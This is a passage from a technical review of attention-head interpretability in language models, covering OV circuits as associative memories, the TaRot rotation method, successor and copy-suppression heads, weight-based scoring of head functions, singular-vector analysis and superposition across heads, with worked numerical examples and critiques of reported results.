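Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models*, carry the argument over to pretrained models. They begin with a one-layer, attention-only transformer and treat the full OV circuit as a matrix $T$ that training adjusts directly. Let $t_{\text{next}}$ be a list of zeros with a 1 at the true next token, $\hat p$ the model's predicted probabilities, $A_j$ the attention weight on the token at position $j$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent is

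$$T \leftarrow T + \eta\,(t_{\text{next}} - \hat p)\,\Bigl(\sum_j A_j\, t_j\Bigr)^{\!\top} .$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", the next token is "Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05. The head puts 0.6 of its attention on "France" and 0.2 on "capital", and the learning rate is 0.1. The entry linking "France" to "Paris" then rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.057. The entry linking "capital" to "Paris" rises by 0.019, although that link will be wrong in most other sentences about capitals. Over training, the table accumulates statistics about which next tokens occur when the head attends to a given token. Singh and colleagues therefore call each head a "mini-LM" (miniature language model), and they expect it to pick up spurious links as well as useful ones.

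They then note that even the largest models have far fewer heads than web text has token associations, so each head must hold many. They conclude that a head's associations are probably in superposition and that nobody can switch off just one of them. Removing or shrinking the head would weaken its good associations along with the bad ones.

Both steps need more than the paper supplies. The update treats every entry of the table as free to move by itself, while in a real head only the value and output matrices move, and they have far fewer weights than the table has entries. We can work out what a step on the output matrix does to the table, using the same notation as before. If the head attends fully to token $x$, the entry from another token $x'$ to output $y$ changes by

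$$\eta\,(W_V e_x \cdot W_V e_{x'}) \sum_k (t_{\text{next}} - \hat p)_k\,(u_k \cdot u_y) .$$

The change is again an overlap of inputs times an overlap of outputs, so an example about France also alters the rows for Japan and Peru, by amounts that depend on how similar their value vectors are to France's. If the overlaps are small, the real step resembles the free step with some noise added. An appendix of *Birth of a Transformer* supports this reading by showing that two narrow factors, each after roughly one gradient step from a random start, encode nearly the same associations as the full matrix. But this result assumes that the narrow dimension is large enough to keep the vectors nearly perpendicular, and it is disputed whether 64 dimensions are enough for the associations of a real head.

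Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that we can't determine a head's exact token table in a deep model with MLP layers and normalization. They instead assume that each head memorizes particular directions to write in.

The strength of the stored links at a given moment of training depends on the training method as well as the text. The update above is plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, or more recently with Muon, which gives equal strength to all the singular directions of a matrix's step. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared idealized versions of the three methods on a single simplified head, which had to learn facts such as "France" plus "capital" gives "Paris". Under gradient descent, the head learned what depends on the relation before what depends on the subject,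 so for a while it would offer any capital for France. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects took about twice as long to learn as the relations. Under the Muon-like method, the two took about equally long. Under the Adam-like method, the order depended on which embeddings the researchers chose, and some choices reversed it. All tokens had perpendicular embeddings, though, so the results don't show what happens when the stored links overlap.

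The number of associations in web text should be compared with the number of orthogonal associations the heads can hold, rather than with the number of heads. A 64-dimensional head can hold 64, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small can hold 9,216. Web text surely contains more than that, but the excess could be in the MLP layers, where much of the research on factual recall has located stored facts. It is also risky to count table entries as separate memories, because tens of thousands of entries in the table of L10H7 follow from one rule. The comparison makes it likely that each head holds several associations, but it doesn't show how they are arranged.

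### Rotating the outputs of heads

Singh and colleagues reason that if a head's links can't be removed one at a time, rotating the head's output may be better than shrinking it. Their method, TaRot, multiplies the averaged value vectors by a rotation matrix before they reach the output matrix. The rotation matrix splits the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by its own angle. TaRot applies to every head in the first half of the layers, because earlier work by the same three researchers and a colleague had located pretrained associations there. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, this gives 32,768 angles. The researchers kept the model's own weights fixed and fitted the angles on 6 to 20 labeled examples per task, with 150 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one.

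They tried four instruction-tuned models on five classification tasks: sorting news articles by topic, judging whether a sentence implies that something happened, following walking directions, naming colors from numerical codes, and checking explanations of what a pronoun refers to. For comparison, they used the same search to find a scaling factor between zero and one for each head. The table shows F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), averaged over the five tasks, with zero and six worked examples in the prompt.

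| Model | No examples: original | Scaled | Rotated | Six examples: original | Scaled | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.482 | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.562 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.608 | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.539 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.463 | 0.619 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.520 | 0.439 | 0.668 | 0.651 | 0.402 | 0.737 |

The abstract reports average relative gains of 23.81% without examples and 11.15% with them. The 11.15% figure matches the table, but the gains listed for the four models without examples are 25.37%, 2.63%, 15.09% and 28.49%, which average 17.9% rather than 23.81%.

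Rotation beat scaling in all eight comparisons, and scaling often left a model worse than it had been. Singh and colleagues attribute this to superposition, because scaling a head changes all its links at once, but a rotation also changes them all. In the previous section's example of three countries spaced evenly on a circle, each country's correct capital leads its nearest rival by 1.5. If we turn the value vectors by 30 degrees, all three leads fall to 0.87. If we turn them by 120 degrees, France yields Tokyo, Japan yields Lima and Peru yields Paris. A rotation is reversible, so it erases nothing, but no angle changes the answer for France and leaves the other two as they were.

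TaRot also adjusts only 64 of the 8,128 independent rotation angles possible in a head with 128 dimensions, in planes set by the arbitrary coordinates of the value vector. Even so, 64 angles per head allow far more flexibility than one scaling factor, and this could explain the better scores whether or not the head holds overlapping links. Rotating the outputs of MLP layers with the same number of angles would have been a useful control.

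Much of the gain comes from a task that has little to do with stored word pairs. In the walking-directions task, the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen2-1.5B's score rose from 0.173 to 0.515, more than half of that model's total improvement. Llama-3-8B's rose from 0.155 to 0.464, about two fifths of its total. The starting scores are far below what guessing would give if the two answers were equally common. With six examples, three models score exactly 0.196 under scaling, and one of them also gets that score under rotation, which would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. A change in how readily a model answers "True" could raise such scores without changing any particular association.

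Scaling moved the outputs further in the desired direction than rotation did on two writing tasks, producing positive film reviews and avoiding toxic text. Singh and colleagues reply that rotation keeps the text more fluent, as rated by GPT-4. In their table, this is true for Qwen2-1.5B and Mistral-7B, but the scaled Llama-3-8B has the higher fluency score on both tasks.

The researchers used the unembedding to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each layer, and found that rotation changed it by less than 0.0001. They infer that TaRot works by weakening unwanted associations rather than by strengthening the right one. The residual stream did shift towards directions that have little effect on the logits, which fits that account. But for the classification tasks, they searched for angles that maximize the probability of the correct answer, and such a small change suggests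 that the search barely raised it. They also did not identify any association that became weaker.

### What a direct measurement would need

The counting test of Bietti and colleagues could also be applied to a trained head. Given a list of pairs, such as the world's countries and their capitals, a researcher would record the vector the head reads for each country in ordinary sentences, pass it through the OV circuit, and check whether the right capital scores highest among all the capitals. The list must be longer than the head's dimension, so the fifteen countries that Lv and colleagues used with L9H8 would be too few.

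A head could score high without storing the capitals. Words that occur in similar texts tend to have similar embeddings, so a head that merely copies "France" could raise the logit of Paris more than that of Tokyo. Earlier layers may also have added the capital to the vector before the head reads it. As a control, we would run the same vectors through a copying matrix of the same rank and count how many capitals it gets right.

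The value vectors would then show how the head arranges its pairs. If they are spread out, with typical overlaps near the 1/8 expected of random directions, the head has a separate entry for each country, and the entries interfere as the outer-product memory predicts. If they instead fall into a few tight clusters, such as one for each continent, the head has stored only a few groups, and something else in the model must pick out the capital. The model must also use what the head writes. If it does, replacing the value vector of "France" with the average over all countries should lower the probability of Paris in real sentences. Singh and colleagues made none of these measurements, so their claim that heads hold associations in superposition remains a hypothesis.

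## The view that a head has a nameable job

On this view, some heads can be described in a single sentence, such as "this head turns each item of a series into the next one". The rival view is that an OV circuit is a memory, which can be described completely only by listing its entries. We can test a one-sentence description on tokens that nobody considered when writing it, and measure how much of the head's effect on ordinary text it accounts for. The two best-known cases date from 2023, and researchers have since looked for similar jobs in other and larger models.

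### From Monday to Tuesday

In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues looked for heads that map Monday to Tuesday, January to February and 1 to 2. They compiled eight series of tokens: the numbers from 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", the words from "first" to "tenth", the letters, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. For every head, they computed the full OV circuit, using the first MLP layer's output in place of the embedding. A head passes the test for "Monday" if attending to that token raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens.

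The test compares only members of the same series, so a head could pass while raising some unrelated word even more. It is still demanding. A copying head would fail, because "Monday" itself would come out on top, and a head that ranked the days at random would pass on about one in seven. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, across the GPT-2, Llama-2 and Pythia families. (Pythia is a set of open models published with snapshots from their training.)

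They studied one of these heads, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, in more detail. Its input vectors seem to have two parts, one for an item's position in its series and one for the series itself. They trained two linear maps to separate the parts, then combined the position of one token with the series of another, so that the position of "second" plus the series of "January" should give "February". On held-out pairs, the combined vector always decoded to the right token. The maps also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet.

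Part of the position information is the last digit. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites vectors as sums of a few learned directions, found directions that numbers with the same last digit tend to share. A linear classifier trained to read the last digit from number tokens was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven series. Replacing one of the autoencoder's directions with another can change what the head writes. If we subtract the "5" direction from "fifth" and add the "7" direction, the head favours "eighth" among the ordinal words.

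When the new digit was larger than the old one, such exchanges worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They failed for days and letters, and they worked much less often when the new digit was smaller. Gould and colleagues traced the last problem to a bias in the head, which raises later members of a series more than earlier ones, so "add one" slightly simplifies the rule.

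On 128 passages of ordinary text, succession accounted for about 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also completes acronyms, so "successor head" describes only its largest job.

### Many pairs under one rule

The eight series contain about 290 pairs, but a head in Pythia-1.4B has only 128 dimensions, so the pairs could not all have directions at right angles if they were unrelated. The split into position and series reduces the number of directions the head needs, as an idealized example shows.

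The days, the months and the words from "first" to "tenth" make 29 tokens. Fifteen perpendicular directions can represent them, with twelve for the positions and three for the series, if each token's vector is the sum of its position and its series. The head moves each position to the next and leaves the series unchanged. If an output token scores one point for the right position and one for the right series, then after "Monday", "Tuesday" scores 2, "Wednesday" and "February" each score 1, and "March" scores 0. This scheme handles nearly all the pairs of a token and its successor without any overlap between directions.

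The rule fails at "Sunday". The head moves position 7 to position 8, which no day has, so all seven days score 1. For the head to produce "Monday", its matrix needs an extra entry for the pair "Sunday" and "Monday". The rule fails in the same way at "December". A matrix can therefore contain both a general rule and a few memorized exceptions, and its form does not distinguish them.

A successor head thus fits both views. It has hundreds of correct entries in its table, as a memory would, and one short rule generates most of them. It is little evidence of how many arbitrary pairs a head can hold, because moving along a direction for "next" does not lead from France to Paris. The evidence for the rule is also stronger for the head's inputs than for the head itself, because when Gould and colleagues passed their recombined vectors through L12H0, it did not always return the right successor.

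Later work suggests caution in identifying these heads by their attention. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on sequences of five items. The models continued the sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. The paper then ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the latest item to itself, as a successor head should. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top heads put at least 78% of their attention there. The top head in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the latest one. The paper concludes that Pythia's mechanism has a different structure. But the ranking may have picked the wrong head, since it ignores the OV circuit, where Gould and colleagues found the successor rule.

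### A head that suppresses copying

L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, as its OV table showed. *Copy Suppression* explains when the head does this, which the table doesn't show. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's job is to suppress a token when the model is about to repeat it.

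The weights support this account of the head's attention. The researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a model predicting that token, and the first MLP layer's outputs as the keys. The matching token got the highest score for 95.72% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors. As a control, the researchers used the first MLP layer's outputs as both queries and keys, and the match was much weaker.

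They also checked the description on a large sample of web text. Half of L10H7's benefit to the model came from 5% of the predictions. Of the cases they sampled from that group, 80% met three conditions: the model was already predicting a token that appeared in the context, L10H7 attended to that token, and the token was among the ten whose scores L10H7 lowered most.

To measure how much of the head's effect the description covers, they removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token, along that token's own unembedding direction. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions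 are identical. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}} .$$

Restricting both what the head writes and where it reads gave 76.9%. Restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2%. In the one percent of cases where the head matters most, the full restriction kept 88.1% of its effect.

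These figures are high for such a severe restriction, but they do not mean that the sentence "suppress what the model is about to repeat" predicts 76.9% of the head's behaviour, because the reduced head still uses the trained head's own attention weights and strengths. The paper acknowledges that it does not explain exactly when, or how strongly, the suppression occurs. The 76.9% figure also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which is most but not all of its effect.

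The better argument for describing L10H7 as a copy-suppression head is that this description replaces several narrower ones. In the giving task, L10H7 appeared to work against the right name. On repeated strings of random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that an induction head would predict. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* lists it among the heads that earlier studies had credited with supporting true answers over false ones in the prompt. Copy suppression would produce that result without any stored fact, because the head lowers the score of the false answer that has just appeared in the text.

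The description also explains part of why later heads made up some of the loss when researchers disabled the three main Name Movers in the giving task. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they suppressed less when there was less copying to suppress.

There is less evidence from other models. The attention test picked out two of the three most strongly suppressing heads in GPT-2 medium, and the researchers found weaker cases in Pythia. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found heads that suppress a repeated name in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads gave 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively, to the name's second occurrence. The paper also found that during training the models first wrote the repeated name when they should not have, and developed the suppression later. This fits one explanation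 proposed in *Copy Suppression*, that such heads form to correct naive copying by earlier heads. But the newer study selected its heads by their effect on sentences with repeated names, so it does not show that suppression is their main job in ordinary text.

### Scoring every head against a list of jobs

Successor heads and L10H7 could be unusual cases. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, therefore scored every head in six models, up to Llama-3.1 70B, against 20 relations. These included copying, country to capital, adjective to comparative, and English to Spanish. Their method, MAPS, needs only the weights. For each relation, it takes a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$, looks up the row for $s$ in the full OV circuit, and counts how often $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries:

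$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{|D_R|} .$$

For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. To find suppression, the method uses the lowest entries instead.

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on short texts such as "This is a document about England" and computed the same score from each head's output. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores for country to capital had a correlation of 0.85. For most relations, the correlation was above 0.7 when the head attended only to the word in question. The table was less reliable for some jobs when the head could also attend to the rest of the text. For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

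In another experiment, they removed the heads that scored highest for a relation and tested the model on questions that need that relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads at random, and they also tested how removing the high-scoring heads affected unrelated tasks. The table gives some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact model | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Unrelated tasks, before and after |
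|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The weights identify heads that matter for a particular relation, including a kind of succession in a 12-billion-parameter model. In the Llama models, the drops were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they exceeded the drops in both comparisons. The share of labelled heads with relations from several categories fell from 38% in GPT-2 xl to 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

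It is less clear that each of these heads has a job in the sense that L10H7 does. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of Pythia 12B's 1,440 heads at a time and found that many heads implement a relation to different degrees. They also credited a head with a relation if it succeeded on 15% of the pairs. That is far above chance, since ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include the right one about once in 5,000 tries. But a head that gets 15 countries out of 100 right looks more like a memory containing some of the capitals than a head that follows the rule "name the capital". The same score supports either the view that the head has a nameable job or the view that it stores individual facts.

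MAPS can also search for jobs that are not on the list. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit stretches most, and the five highest outputs for each token. They asked the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads, and in 60% to 96% of those in each middle or upper layer. One pattern linked a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. But the descriptions are based on 30 rows out of about 50,000, so a head could follow a pattern in those rows and have unrelated associations in the rest of its table.

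### Reading a head along its singular vectors

A head may also have readable parts even if no sentence describes the whole. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black looked for such parts in the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's OV circuits, reading each vector as a list of tokens. In head 10 of layer 22, the second vector gave words about writing, the third and fourth about recording, the fifth and sixth about journals and newspapers, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. In another head of the same layer, each vector had a clear topic, such as frost, rain, killing or dogs, but the topics had no common theme.

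The first direction of a head usually contained only very common words, some heads had no clear themes, and the lists were harder to read in early layers. Random matrices gave no themes, so the themes must come from the trained weights. But Millidge and Black counted readable directions only for MLP layers, and their evidence about heads consists of examples. One reader pointed out that the same decomposition, applied to a table of which words occur in which documents, has long been known to give thematic lists. A readable list may therefore reflect which words often occur together rather than a separate operation of the head. Elhelo and Geva add that such a list leaves out how the head links inputs to outputs, which one must know to tell what the head does.

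Millidge and Black had no success reading QK circuits this way, but later researchers found meaning in the circuits' singular vectors. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why this should work. A match between singular vectors and features needs explaining because singular vectors are perpendicular to one another by definition, while features need not be.

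Researchers extended the toy model of superposition with an attention head. The model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions and must recover them from each vector. Without the head, it arranges the features in ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The head must attend to another position when feature 0 is present at the current token and feature 1 is present at that position. After training, the head's QK circuit had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along these features. The other 18 features had moved into directions perpendicular to both.

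The same happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where 20 pairs of features mattered to the head. Each pair had its own singular vectors, with the most important pair first.

Franco and colleagues proved a result for a single pair. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur at the current token, and let $x_1$ be the one the head should respond to. The trained QK circuit then has rank one, and its singular vector on that side is proportional to

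$$(X X^\top)^{-1} x_1 .$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise, the singular vector tilts away from the features that $x_1$ overlaps with. For example, if the only features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. This is perpendicular to $x_2$, so the head does not respond to $x_2$, but it is also 37 degrees away from $x_1$, so someone who took the singular vector for the feature would be wrong by that angle.

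The features of real models are unevenly spread. When Franco and colleagues fixed the toy features in arrangements about as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between feature and singular vector stayed above 0.75, an angle of at most about 41 degrees. The match is much closer than chance but not exact.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested a consequence instead. If $r$ and $s$ are the vectors at the current and the attended position, the attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors:

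$$\sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot s) .$$

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should make up most of the score. In Pythia-160M, the researchers examined heads known to take part in the giving task and subtracted the average score of the other positions. Early in training, many terms contributed. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values. Counts were similarly low for most of the heads tested in GPT-2.

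The count can make a head look more concentrated than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms were 3, 1, −1 and −1, the total would be 2 and the count would be one, since the first term alone exceeds the total. Some heads also showed much less concentration than others. More importantly for token associations, the experiments concern the QK circuit. The proof relies on the head's choice among positions, so it does not automatically extend to what an OV circuit writes.

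### More associations than directions

If a head stores more associations than it has dimensions, its singular vectors cannot list them one by one, as the circle of three countries showed. A reader raised this objection with Millidge and Black. They agreed but suggested that a singular vector might still give a useful average of similar items if the network stores them close together.

A small example shows what such an average would hide. Suppose that an outer-product memory links France, Germany, Italy and Spain to their capitals, and that any two countries overlap by 0.5, as do any two capitals. The singular values are then 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The strongest direction reads all four countries equally and raises all four capitals equally, so a researcher would label it "European capitals". The three weak directions contain everything that makes the head answer Paris rather than Berlin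 for France. Because their singular values are equal, the decomposition does not determine them individually. This example has only four pairs in four dimensions, and with more pairs than dimensions, the weak directions would have to be mixtures as well.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the unembedding onto a head's whole subspace and lists representative tokens, which avoids choosing individual directions. This identifies the region the head works in, but it does not separate the pairs either.

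Trained models appear to use their weak directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices, and reports clear departures among both the smallest and the largest values. It also reports that the singular vectors in both ranges overlap with important directions in the models' activations. A researcher who examines only the top few directions of a head could therefore miss much of what it has learned.

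The paper treats agreement with a random matrix as a sign that nothing was learned. This assumption is doubtful when a matrix stores many unrelated pairs. If the matrix is the sum of the pairs' outer products, each entry is a sum of many small independent contributions, and the singular values come to resemble those of a random matrix. The part of a head that looks like noise could therefore be empty, or it could hold most of the arbitrary pairs.

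Franco and colleagues also trained toy heads with more relevant features than dimensions. Most singular vectors still matched a feature, while the least important features shared a pair of singular vectors. If heads in language models behave the same way, their top singular vectors could be easy to name even when the remaining features overlap.

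## The view that computations are shared among heads

Researchers found successor heads and L10H7 by examining heads one at a time, which works only if a model keeps each computation inside one head. The rival view is that heads are the wrong units because computations are shared among them. A layer of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons, with each feature a weighted combination of neurons, and a layer of heads might likewise carry out more attention computations than it has heads. In a note that Anthropic published in May 2023, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan used the term "attentional feature" for a relationship between pairs of tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of heads.

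### More skip-trigrams than heads

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for these units in small one-layer transformers. They used trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so all the learning happened in the heads. The training texts were random sequences of tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. These skip-trigrams shared a source token and conflicted as "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" do.

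The obvious solution gives each skip-trigram its own head. One head attends to "keep" only from "in" and makes "mind" more likely, while another attends to "keep" only from "at" and makes "bay" more likely. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the trained models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The researchers drew wiring diagrams of the results, but as they added skip-trigrams, the diagrams soon became too complex to read. The May note didn't explain how the heads arrived at the right answers.

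Mathwin and colleagues, in *Gated Attention Blocks*, describe one way for two heads to hold three such skip-trigrams. We can illustrate it by adding "keep ... on going" to the other two. Head A attends to "keep" from "in" and "on", and head B attends to it from "at" and "on". With suitable OV circuits, the logits are:

| Text so far | Heads that attend to "keep" | mind | bay | going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
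| keep ... in | A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| keep ... at | B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| keep ... on | A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neither head alone would ever predict "going". After "on", the two heads cancel each other's contributions to "mind" and "bay", which leaves "going" as the top prediction. If we removed head B, the model would continue "keep ... on" with "mind". This example meets the strict definition of superposition across heads, since "keep ... on going" depends on both heads and each also handles another skip-trigram.

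In principle, two heads could hold any number of these skip-trigrams. For a fixed source token, one head's table of current token against output has rank one, so the sum of two such tables can have rank two. As Wong's circle showed, rank two is enough for any number of different top outputs. Here, the coordinates of each point on the circle are the attention weights that the two heads give to "keep". These weights can't be negative, so the points all lie on a quarter of the circle. Five skip-trigrams spaced evenly along it are 22.5 degrees apart, and each correct answer scores 1 while the next-highest answer scores 0.92. The heads correspond to the dimensions in the toy models of features, and adding more skip-trigrams to the same heads shrinks the gap between these two scores.

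Trained models don't necessarily use this arrangement. Mathwin and colleagues trained a four-head model on five skip-trigrams. For each of four skip-trigrams, one head could produce the right answer without the others, and only the fifth depended on all four heads. This is less sharing than the May note reported. The attention weights also didn't match the construction exactly, and Mathwin and colleagues did not investigate what the model did instead.

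### One rule in two heads

In July 2023, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that they had worked out the algorithm of a simpler, two-head model. As the opening section described, one head always predicts the continuation, and the other cancels that prediction unless the shared source token is present. The following table gives each head's contribution to the logits, with 3 as an arbitrary strength:

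| Text so far | Head 0: mind | Head 0: bay | Head 1: mind | Head 1: bay | Sum: mind | Sum: bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| keep ... at | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "in" without "keep" | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "at" without "keep" | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The "if" in this rule comes from competition for attention. Whenever "keep" is present, it draws head 1's attention away from the current token.

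Adding another skip-trigram, such as "keep ... on going", requires a new row in each OV table but no new head. Anthropic concluded in its July note that two heads can model a large number of these skip-trigrams with zero loss. But if there are more continuations than head dimensions, their directions must overlap inside each head. That would be superposition within a head, so the crowding that seemed to force heads to share computations may occur inside each head instead.

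Counting skip-trigrams was therefore the wrong measure in the May experiment, because they outnumbered the heads but all followed the same conditional rule. A language model with trained embeddings may need only one head for this rule. The direct path from the current token could raise "mind" after "in", as head 0 does, leaving one head to cancel it.

Trained models divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads, whereas in the table one head does all the predicting and the other all the cancelling. Presumably each head predicted the continuations in its own share and cancelled those in the other's. Whether this is superposition across heads depends on what we count as a behaviour. If each skip-trigram is a separate behaviour, both heads take part in all of them. If the behaviour is the conditional rule, there is only one, and each head carries out part of it. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah's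 doubts about the name concerned superposition in the strict sense, in which features are directions.

The same ambiguity arises with simpler sums. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that tests whether a number is divisible by six. One component adds 1 to the logit of "yes" for every even number, another adds 1 for every multiple of three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and −1.5 for 7, so only multiples of six get a positive score. If we removed either component, the model would answer "no" to everything, although each component has a simple job and the two jobs don't overlap. The component for even numbers could also help to test for divisibility by ten, but it would then take part in two behaviours only because it was useful for both. Shared work and reuse therefore don't show that a model has run out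 of components.

### Five computations in two heads

A toy model can show that a shortage of heads leads to superposition only if it has several independent computations, too few heads, and no exact solution like the cancelling rule. The model Anthropic described in January 2024 comes closer to meeting these conditions. The researchers generated five random OV circuits and kept them fixed. For each training example, they filled the residual stream at several positions with random numbers and drew a random attention pattern for each of the five computations. Most entries in the OV circuits and attention patterns were zero. The target was the sum of the five outputs, with negative numbers set to zero.

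The model learned only how to mix the five computations into two heads. It had one pair of numbers for each computation, $m_k$, which determined how much of that computation's attention pattern went into each head. It used the same pair to mix the OV circuits. Let $X$ contain the residual stream, with one column for each position, and let $A_k$ and $W_k$ be the attention pattern and OV circuit of computation $k$. If we multiply out the mixtures, the two heads together produce

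$$\sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l)\, W_l X A_k^\top$$

before the model sets negative numbers to zero. The terms with $k = l$ are the five correct computations, each multiplied by the squared length of its pair. The other terms are interference, in which one computation's attention pattern moves information through another computation's OV circuit. To remove all the interference without dropping any computation, the five pairs would have to be at right angles to one another, which is impossible in two dimensions.

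After training the model, the researchers plotted the five pairs as points in a plane and found an arrangement that strongly resembled those in the earlier toy models of features. This is better evidence than the skip-trigram experiment for two reasons. The researchers had generated the five computations themselves, so they knew how many there were. The model also could not implement all five exactly, so either the computations had to interfere with one another or some had to be left out.

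The formula also suggests why the geometry resembled that of the toy models of features. Those models multiply each feature's signal by dot products between the features' directions, and this model does the same with computations. The researchers chose this way of mixing, so a similar arrangement was to be expected. The arrangement depended on sparse OV circuits, probably because interference from a sparse circuit affects only a few coordinates, while interference from a dense circuit affects nearly all of them.

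The two heads in this model also differ from real ones because the model received its attention patterns ready-made and could combine them with negative weights, whereas a softmax never produces negative attention. Arranging the five pairs in a pentagon requires some negative coordinates. Without them, all five pairs would lie in a quarter of the plane, where no two directions can have a negative dot product. The model would then lose the pentagon's advantage from negative interference, much of which disappears when negative numbers become zero.

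Even so, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues cite the result in *Progress on Attention* as a motive for their search for shared computations in trained language models. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) pursued the same idea by replacing ordinary attention layers with thousands of heads that each have a one-dimensional output.

### When heads learn to divide the work

Other toy models learned their own attention patterns. In 2023, two researchers built one in which the attending token is always the same, so it can't cause the conflict. Each text contains two signal tokens, drawn from the numbers 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens, and ends with the token 0. The model must then name the pair of signal tokens, in either order, from ten possible pairs, including repetitions such as 3 and 3. This is difficult because the right output after attending to 3 depends on the other signal token, which may be at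 a position the head ignores.

A one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions solved the task perfectly. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so between them they always covered both signal tokens. The order also carried information. If the first of these heads attends to 3, the text contains no 2, so its OV table needn't raise the pair 2–3. For a text containing 3 and 4, the heads do the following:

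| Order of attention | Attends to | Pairs whose logits rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 |

Only 3–4 gets a contribution from both heads, so it ranks highest. The researchers called this "computation in superposition" because the heads interfere with each other and their outputs agree only on the right answer.

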